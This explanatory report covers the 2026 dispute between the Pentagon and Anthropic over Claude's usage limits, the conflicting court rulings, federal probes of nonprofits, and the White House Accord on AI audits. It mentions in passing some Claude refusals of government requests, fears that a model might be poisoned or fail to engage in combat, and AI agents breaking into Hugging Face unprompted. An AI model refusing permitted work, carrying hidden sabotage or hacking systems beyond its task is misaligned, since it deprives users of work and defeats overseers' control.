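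Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

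In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency might lawfully hold far more records about Americans than its staff could read, and a model could read them all.

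The Pentagon objected partly because voters elect a president and a Congress to decide what the military may do, and Dario Amodei is not elected. It also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but if an officer has to call a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation, the supplier has something close to a veto.

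### The deadline

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Part of his memo was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order applied to every supplier, not only Anthropic.

The private negotiations stayed polite, but both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

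Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then told Amodei that unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and the rest of the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat, which implied that the government needed Claude, is hard to reconcile with the first, which treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use.

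Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

### Two posts on 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

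A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic and Amodei had "attempted to strong-arm the United States military", "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

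Agencies with no military role also obeyed. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage lenders, announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

### What the designation does in law

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive purchases, including as a subcontractor, without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notices under two laws the next day. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power, in September 2025.

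| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases affected | The Defense Department's national security systems | Covered federal purchases; in this case the Defense Department's |
| Kind of risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
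| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
| Status in mid-November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Neither law allowed Hegseth to bar defense contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded this and asked Lin to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. He had not withdrawn it when she ruled in August.

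Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He said it had then become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat.

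That last fear turned out to have no technical basis. Anthropic testified that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

### Why the California court found retaliation

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in the D.C. Circuit over the § 4713 designation and in Lin's court over the other designation and the two posts. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to block the § 4713 designation during its case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the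 supply of AI during a military conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

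The government argued that bargaining over a contract is not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was talking about the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not contest the deterrent effect.

She relied heavily on officials' written statements as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and attacked its rhetoric, and she quoted his line about effective altruism as part of the evidence. Michael's memo attributed the rise in risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No official had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael finished his analysis one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation it was supposed to justify.

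The government reasonably replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years while the department praised the company and gave it clearances. She also inferred from a late government filing that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic, since the department now said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed.

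That inference is doubtful. Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that agreeing would save the company. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But the email also weakens the government's case, because an official who thought a supplier might sabotage his weapons would be unlikely to seek a contract with it.

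Lin heard both sides on 30 July, in a session that Parloff (2026) live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

She ruled for Anthropic on other grounds too. Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The law also requires the Secretary to determine that milder measures would not be enough, and the record did not show which ones he had considered. The government had also labeled Anthropic a danger to the country without first giving it any chance to respond. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

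Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, something a company with no ties to effective altruism could also have done. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, which is the legal claim closest to the question of effective altruism.

### Why the appeals court upheld the ban

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

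Katsas took "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713 to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", so the government did not need to show malice.

Katsas then said the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it. He cited Anthropic's ability to train Claude to decline certain tasks, Claude's earlier refusals of some government requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

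The two incidents are weak evidence. Lin writes that the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

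The argument about training is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the incidents. The department tests every version before using it, but no set of tests can cover everything that might happen in a war. That limit applies to any supplier's model, however, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than other AI models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on the company's willingness to enforce its limits. Officials judged that willingness largely from Anthropic's refusal to sign and what its leaders said.

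The majority rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. It also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards gave the company due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so party doesn't fully explain the split.

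The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one designation, which concerned the Pentagon's own purchases. Lin also judged a government-wide ban and a boycott that officials could not defend in law. One can think both that the Pentagon may refuse to rely on Claude and that Trump and Hegseth went much further to make an example of Anthropic. But the courts directly disagree about why the Pentagon made its formal designations.

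### Is the designation still in force?

Some reports after the appeal confused the two designations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* wrote that Lin's injunction was "keeping the ban lifted", but the injunction does not cover the § 4713 designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defense contractors to treat the § 4713 designation as an active order, which can mean tracing every use of Claude in covered work, certifying the results and removing Claude.

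On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept because the ruling could cover any American supplier whose product has built-in limits. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains about the uncertainty for contractors.

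The request was still undecided on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A quarrel over contract terms

The dispute began as a disagreement about who sets the terms of use, and for the Pentagon it may have remained one. Hegseth's clause was for every supplier. His ultimatum gave Anthropic a chance to comply, and Michael was still looking for a deal after the designation. The D.C. Circuit named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the decision in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

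But a buyer who can't agree on terms normally buys from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy. A contract dispute gives the Pentagon no reason to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or to forbid a company that sells it boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The treatment of other companies would be a good test of the department's motives. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If he was right, OpenAI accepted what Anthropic had refused, and a contract dispute would explain the different treatment. If OpenAI obtained real limits on the same uses, the department punished one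 company for a position it accepted from another. The only account of OpenAI's terms in the evidence before Lin was this memo by an angry competitor, so that evidence can't settle the matter.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so the employees' support is a sign that people elsewhere in the industry feared the same treatment.

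### Retaliation for speaking out

Anthropic's public criticism explains the scale of the punishment better than the contract terms do. Michael wrote that hostility in the press had raised the company's risk level. Both officials announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before the department had done the paperwork that the law requires. The written reasons are stronger evidence than the timing, which proves little by itself because the talks reached deadlock in the same weeks as the publicity.

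Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon in this dispute, rather than its general views on AI policy, seems to have counted against it. It had supported California's SB 53 in 2025, and David Sacks had accused it of regulatory capture that October, but neither stopped the department from negotiating. Amodei gave a different account in the leaked memo, blaming the company's support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump, as well as its red lines. He was in a position to know how officials had treated him, but he also had a reason to give his staff a flattering explanation.

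The government was soon working with Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and on 17 April Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat six weeks earlier.

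Lin took this as a sign that officials had never really feared sabotage. The government could answer that a tool for finding software flaws is very different from a model inside a weapon, and that it needed the best tool available. Cyber defense was also not one of the two disputed uses. The cooperation therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with, but it is compatible with either a narrower dispute over terms or retaliation. Lin thought it plausible that officials would quietly make a deal after punishing the company in public.

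### Hostility to effective altruism

Hegseth's post is the main evidence that ideology mattered. Trump's use of "woke" and the January heading about "Utopian Idealism" also suggest that it did. But three days before he called Anthropic's position sanctimonious, Hegseth told its leaders that their concerns were understandable. Lin quotes Michael's memo at length, and none of the quoted passages mentions effective altruism. The movement's name seems to have been more an insult for a company that had said no than the reason for punishing it.

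The timing supports this. Anthropic's early funders and staff had ties to effective altruism long before the department vetted the company and gave it a contract. The White House campaign against the movement did not peak until September 2026, seven months after the designation.

There is a more respectable argument based on the company's beliefs. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world. Presumably, the think tank's reasoning is that people who believe AI could be catastrophic are more likely to interfere with how others use it. A buyer may reasonably ask whether a supplier's convictions will affect the product. But if warnings about AI count as evidence of disloyalty,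 a company that keeps quiet about its model's dangers will look like the safer supplier.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord with Trump and five other technology companies on 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. If the administration had wanted to drive Anthropic out because of its links with effective altruism, it would have had little reason to include the company, especially since a memo attacking those links had appeared in the press the week before. But the Accord is voluntary, and Trump had an obvious interest in getting all the leading developers to sign. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was still in force in mid-November.

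## What has the government done to AI safety advocacy groups?

The government has taken no publicly known formal action against a nonprofit because of its ties to effective altruism. News searches up to early December 2026 for "effective altruism" and for Coefficient Giving found many hostile statements but no investigation, subpoena, audit, lost grant or contract, or threat to tax-exempt status. This finding is less certain for METR, RAND, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the main campaign groups, because the searches did not cover them by name.

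Some government action could also be secret. Tax audits are confidential, grand juries hear evidence in private, and a charity that receives a subpoena may not want its donors to know. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in November that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat, Khaleej Times reports, but a lawyer would be unlikely to recommend openness to an organisation under investigation.

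The movement still has some reason to worry, because since September 2025 the administration has set up new ways to investigate nonprofits and their donors. The stated purpose is to stop political violence.

### An order about political violence

An assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025. Twelve days later Trump designated antifa, a loose label for militant anti-fascists, a "domestic terrorist organization". On 25 September he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). In it he demanded a national strategy to disrupt groups "that foment political violence" before they commit violent acts, according to *Trump FBI and IRS Team Up to Probe US Nonprofit Groups*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams.

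Trump told FBI-led task forces to look at recruitment and funding as well as the violence itself, according to Devex's *Trump's scrutiny of nonprofits escalates*. Inside Political Law's legal guide, *Practical Advice for Nonprofits and Donors* (2025), adds that investigators are to examine the officers and employees of organisations that fund such acts. They are also to look for breaches of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign backer to register with the Justice Department.

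The head of the Internal Revenue Service must make sure that no tax-exempt body is "directly or indirectly" financing political violence, the website Freedom Bunker reports. "Indirectly" could cover a great deal. If a foundation paid for a charity's training course and a former student later firebombed an office, the foundation would have helped pay for the attacker's education, even though nobody there knew what he would do. A prosecutor could not convict the foundation on those facts, but an investigator might well ask for its records.

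Pam Bondi, then attorney general, issued instructions for carrying out the memorandum on 4 December 2025. According to CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links*, she told prosecutors and federal agents to prioritize cases against antifa and other "extremist" groups, and to consider whether those groups had committed tax crimes. She also ordered the FBI to list groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, so prosecutors have to charge other offenses.

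Bondi's list of the causes that domestic terrorists pursue does not mention AI, but it includes "extreme views in favor of mass migration and open borders" and "anti-Americanism". An official who wanted to fit effective altruism into these categories could easily find grounds, because some effective altruists have argued for open borders and the Pentagon's slogan of September 2026 was "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Bondi was writing about people who use or threaten violence for those causes, not about, for example, an economist who publishes a paper in favour of open borders.

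In March 2026 CBS News reported that the FBI and IRS were setting up a joint command centre at the FBI, with tax agents on one-year assignments. The IRS's criminal unit confirmed it was working with the FBI to investigate people and organisations that "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence".

There is a respectable case for this work, because violent groups need money and tax agents are good at tracing it. The violence is also real. That same month, a Texas court convicted nine people, whom prosecutors described as an antifa cell, of crimes that included the attempted murder of a police officer. Critics dispute how loosely connected to the violence an investigation's targets may be.

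### Four criminal investigations, no names

In November 2026, the New York Times described an internal IRS status report on the criminal unit's work from March to July. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of the Times article, the IRS has opened at least four criminal investigations, and the unit referred at least four tax-exempt groups for civil audits. The IRS also assigned agents to nine grand juries and helped the FBI search nonprofits' annual tax returns for problems.

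The status report doesn't identify the targets, so an EA-linked group could be among them, but its examples all concern other matters. After protesters clashed with immigration officers at a detention centre in Newark, IRS officials examined the financial records of people arrested there, including subpoenaed records of Venmo payments. They also examined businesses they believed were funding the protesters. The task force worked on shootings at a Washington press dinner and a San Diego mosque, and one of its priorities was people who threaten government officials or publish their private details.

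The officials who wrote the status report wanted wider powers. They complained that some possible financial crimes went unpursued because nobody had threatened a government body, its property or its staff. They asked for authority to look into abuse of "501(c)(3) organizations and/or individuals with nexus to terrorism." (A 501(c)(3) is the ordinary kind of American tax-exempt charity.)

The phrase "with nexus to terrorism" could apply to the organisations as well as the individuals, in which case investigators would still need a link to terrorism. If it applies only to the individuals, agents could investigate the misuse of any charity, including an AI safety group that had done too much lobbying or filed a careless return. The officials were only asking, and there is no report that anyone agreed.

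Officials also discussed a quick audit that would end the tax-exempt status of organisations whose leaders were under indictment. IRS lawyers doubted that it was legally sound, and the agency has not adopted it.

### What the law allows

It is illegal for the president or vice president to tell the IRS to audit any taxpayer, and a charity typically loses its tax-exempt status only after an audit, according to Bloomberg Government's *How the Trump Administration Could Target Nonprofits, Explained* (2025). So Trump could not lawfully ask the IRS to audit Coefficient Giving. But the statute only covers requests about a particular taxpayer, so an instruction to look for a type of misconduct, as in NSPM-7, can comply with it. The statute also applies to most of the cabinet, but not to the attorney general.

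IRS rules provide another protection. The agency's manual bars criminal investigators from opening a case because of someone's political affiliation, according to a Mondaq article by the IRS's first National Fraud Counsel, now retired. Investigators are supposed to start from a lead, such as a whistleblower's tip. But the article also cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to reorganise the criminal unit to make it easier to pursue left-leaning groups. An agency can rewrite its own manual far more easily than Congress can change a statute. Fox Rothschild's *FBI and IRS Team Up to Probe Nonprofits* (2026) describes it as unclear whether the unit would follow its own procedures.

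Trump's designation of antifa does not by itself let the IRS skip an audit. Federal law suspends the tax exemption of designated terrorist organisations, but that provision covers foreign groups. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups Is Likely to Face Legal Challenges*, one expert argues that using it against domestic groups would violate the First Amendment, and says he is "very skeptical" that even today's courts would allow it. Devex's *What is Trump doing to US nonprofits and philanthropies* recounts that Republicans in Congress tried in 2024 to give the IRS more freedom to call an organisation a terrorist group and end its exemption, but the bill failed.

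The FBI's list raises a different legal problem. Tom Brzozowski, formerly the Justice Department's counsel on domestic terrorism, told CBS News that agents may read public information freely but need some factual basis for suspicion, known as predication, before they store it in a government database. He wondered what basis the FBI had for listing groups to investigate.

A group has a First Amendment right to argue that AI could kill everyone, even if the argument is wrong or the group's donors are rich, but the government can still open a tax investigation that it would have opened anyway. An investigation with a neutral pretext is hard to fight. Almost every organisation has made some mistake in its paperwork, and a charity would have to prove that officials cared more about its opinions than about the mistake. The public attacks on effective altruism would help it do so, since a federal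 judge has already used officials' hostile posts as evidence of motive in the case over Anthropic's designation.

### Could it spread to AI?

Extending these measures to AI safety groups is a possibility. No report says that officials have done it or plan to.

The closest the government has come so far to acting against AI safety advocacy groups is a request to investigate opponents of data centres. On 22 September 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury Secretary and the head of the IRS to investigate tax-exempt groups that they said were linked to China and were campaigning against American data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a sympathetic article on a conservative site, names several left-wing groups but none linked to effective altruism.

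The chairmen had some evidence of foreign money. They wrote that a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, had moved $278 million to US advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous charitable fund. A federal grand jury was also examining his funding, according to JNS's *Justice Dept launches grand jury probe into Shanghai-based businessman*. Jay Clayton led that investigation as a federal prosecutor in New York before Trump chose him to head the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton therefore knows how to investigate a donor's network, but this isn't evidence that he plans to investigate another.

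The evidence that China created the opposition is much weaker. X found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but only about 200 of them were posting complaints about data centres. OpenAI said that the people behind some accounts it had banned had exploited existing disputes over energy prices. The lawmakers' accusation that China was "throwing gasoline on the fire", reported by Nomani and Mizell (2026) in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, also implies that the opposition already existed.

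If officials wanted to make the same complaint about effective altruists, they might start with Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's large donors, because he is Estonian. Coefficient's main donors are American. Officials would need evidence that a group acted at Tallinn's request or under his direction, since taking his money doesn't by itself make it a foreign agent under the law.

Officials might also get their material from private critics, as they have before. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, published a report accusing George Soros's Open Society Foundations of giving more than $80 million to terrorist and "pro-terror" groups. A Justice Department official reportedly cited it when urging prosecutors to investigate groups that Soros funds, and Trump asked law enforcement to use it as a basis for investigations. According to Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has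 Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*, the center's president later admitted that the report contained no evidence fit for a prosecution, but said it showed "smoke" that the authorities could reasonably investigate.

Critics of effective altruism have already produced material of this kind. The Stanford Review has listed grants, jobs and political donations, and DataRepublican announced a map of the network drawn from more than 25 gigabytes of files. Both are private projects, and there are no reports that an official has cited either when requesting an investigation. If an official did, the groups named could face legal bills long before anyone tested whether the material proved anything.

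### What an indictment can do before a trial

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an Alabama nonprofit that tracks hate groups, does not work on AI, but its case shows how quickly a charge can interfere with a charity's income.

On 21 April 2026 the Justice Department charged the Southern Poverty Law Center with 11 counts, including wire fraud and false statements to a bank. Prosecutors say it told donors it was fighting violent extremists, then secretly paid some of their leaders, including a neo-Nazi, for information through bank accounts in the names of shell companies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the group was "not dismantling extremism, but funding it", as quoted in The Yeshiva World's *DOJ Charges Southern Poverty Law Center With Fraud*.

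The SPLC replies that its informants helped the FBI put violent extremists in jail. It has pleaded not guilty and asked the court to dismiss the case as a vindictive prosecution.

The history of the investigation gives that request some support. According to CBS News' *No tax charges filed in Southern Poverty Law Center probe*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, the FBI opened the case in 2018, during Trump's first term, because it suspected the SPLC's finance chief of stealing from the group. Agents began looking for tax crimes in 2019, but no charges followed. The Justice Department reopened the case in 2025. In February 2026, IRS lawyers declined to support a prosecution, because a Treasury rule exempts charities from filing returns for payments to informants about crime. Investigators had also found that some bank employees helped set up the accounts, which makes it harder to argue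 that the SPLC deceived the banks. None of this settles whether the SPLC deceived its donors.

Fidelity and Vanguard told investors that they would make no grants to the SPLC while the charges were pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They tracked California hate groups. Now, Trump’s DOJ charges donors were defrauded*, which cites the New York Times. Both are associated with large donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into such a fund, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund legally controls the money and can refuse the recommendation. The indictment therefore cut off an important source of donations before any trial, though supporters could still donate to the SPLC directly.

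An AI safety group could lose money in the same way, since people with valuable technology shares often use these funds. But it might be harder to accuse such a group of deceiving its donors. The SPLC raised money from a wide public that may not have known about its informants, whereas a research group would have trouble deceiving a single big donor who reads its reports.

AI safety depends on Coefficient for most of its money, so an indictment of Coefficient would do far more damage than an indictment of a single campaign group. Even charges based on weak evidence could frighten off Coefficient's partners and disrupt hundreds of projects in a week.

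Threats can cost charities money too. In April 2025 The Intercept (2025) found that large donors were pulling back after officials threatened nonprofits' tax-exempt status, even though the administration had said it would not go ahead with rumoured orders. Talking Points Memo later described progressive groups hiring lawyers and guards, switching to encrypted messages and looking for ways to move money abroad. One organisation that runs projects on behalf of others was turning each project into a separate company, so that an investigation of one might not bring down the rest. These groups work on subjects such as immigration, climate and civil rights. An AI safety group that took the same precautions would have less money for its work, even if the government never opened a case.

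### State laws and access to officials

The administration has done more direct harm to the policies these groups support than to the groups themselves. Many of them focused on state law because Congress was slow, and supported California's SB 53. The administration wants federal policy to override, or pre-empt, such laws.

In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

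This is expensive for a small campaign group, which may have to defend in court and in Congress a law it thought it had already won. But the order is a poor example of punishing effective altruists, because it singled out a Colorado law about discrimination by algorithms, which mostly concerns civil rights and consumer groups. Objecting to a patchwork of state rules is also a normal policy argument, and even Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. The disagreement is about what that standard would contain. Safety groups would get much of what they want if a stronger national law replaced SB 53, but they would lose years of work if it were overridden and nothing took its place.

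Access to officials is harder to measure. The best-documented refusal involves a company, Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that White House officials advised against a meeting between its CEO, Dario Amodei, and Trump. The administration's plans for checking AI systems also exclude nonprofits from auditing, so evaluators such as METR would lose both work and access.

Every administration chooses whom to listen to, and President Biden's listened to RAND. Meetings at the White House are valuable to an advocacy group, but it has no legal right to them. A group that loses them can still go to Congress, where members of both parties are concerned about AI safety. The Stanford Review reports that the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced his "kill switch" bill in July 2026 on the same day that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill on advanced AI.

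### The FTC investigates the companies

One federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened a formal inquiry into AI safety that targets AI developers. On 30 September 2026 an official at the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. By mid-October the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

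The subpoenas ask for marketing materials and internal documents, which let them compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. Investigators could check, for example, whether a company advertised a product as secure while its engineers were reporting escapes.

International Business Times links the inquiry to a series of AI safety incidents. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in may have added to the FTC's interest but can't have prompted the inquiry. The FTC was investigating the safety of AI products in the same autumn that Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

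The inquiry is also unlikely to be part of a campaign against effective altruism, because the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and OpenAI's president is a major donor to Trump's super PAC.

Some nonprofits could still become witnesses. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation, so the company's files presumably contain their emails and drafts. The FTC could request those papers as evidence about OpenAI without suspecting either group of wrongdoing.

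## Who does the administration want to check AI systems?

On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. Fifteen days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, in which each company promised to let outsiders check its safety controls. In the outside checks that the administration has accepted, companies take part by choice and nobody gains the power to stop a release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wants professional auditors to do the checking rather than nonprofits such as METR. The Accord does not require this, so a company can still use a nonprofit.

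### A month's access instead of three

In the slimmed-down executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. The draft that Sacks had helped block asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI called the final version an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

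In August, Sacks attacked a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. He said the AI version would really be a government agency that tests and approves models before release, and that Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were behind it. He said models would wait in a queue, like drivers at the DMV, and "it's gonna slow us down horribly", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

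Sacks's objection applies much more to a licence than to an audit. If testers found that a model could break into a bank's computers, officials in a licensing system could refuse to approve it. Under the June order, they can warn the company and ask it to wait, but the company decides whether to do so. Sacks can therefore accept audits and still oppose a regulator, as long as the auditor cannot delay a release.

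### The four commitments

The Accord is a single page, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its text at length. Each company commits itself to four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
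2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. A partnership with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

Trump signed, as did Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

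The first commitment is a substantial concession to the people Trump had been mocking. A model that hacks into a system without being told to is a small case of losing control, and OpenAI's agents had done that to Hugging Face in July. Howard Lutnick's June 2025 list of AI risks had not included this risk.

The government has no way to enforce the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

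Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company can choose its own auditor and decide what to show it, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the result. The FTC could still act against a company that falsely claimed to have had an audit, because that would deceive its customers. But the Accord sets no penalty for a company that skips the audit and admits it, although a state law might.

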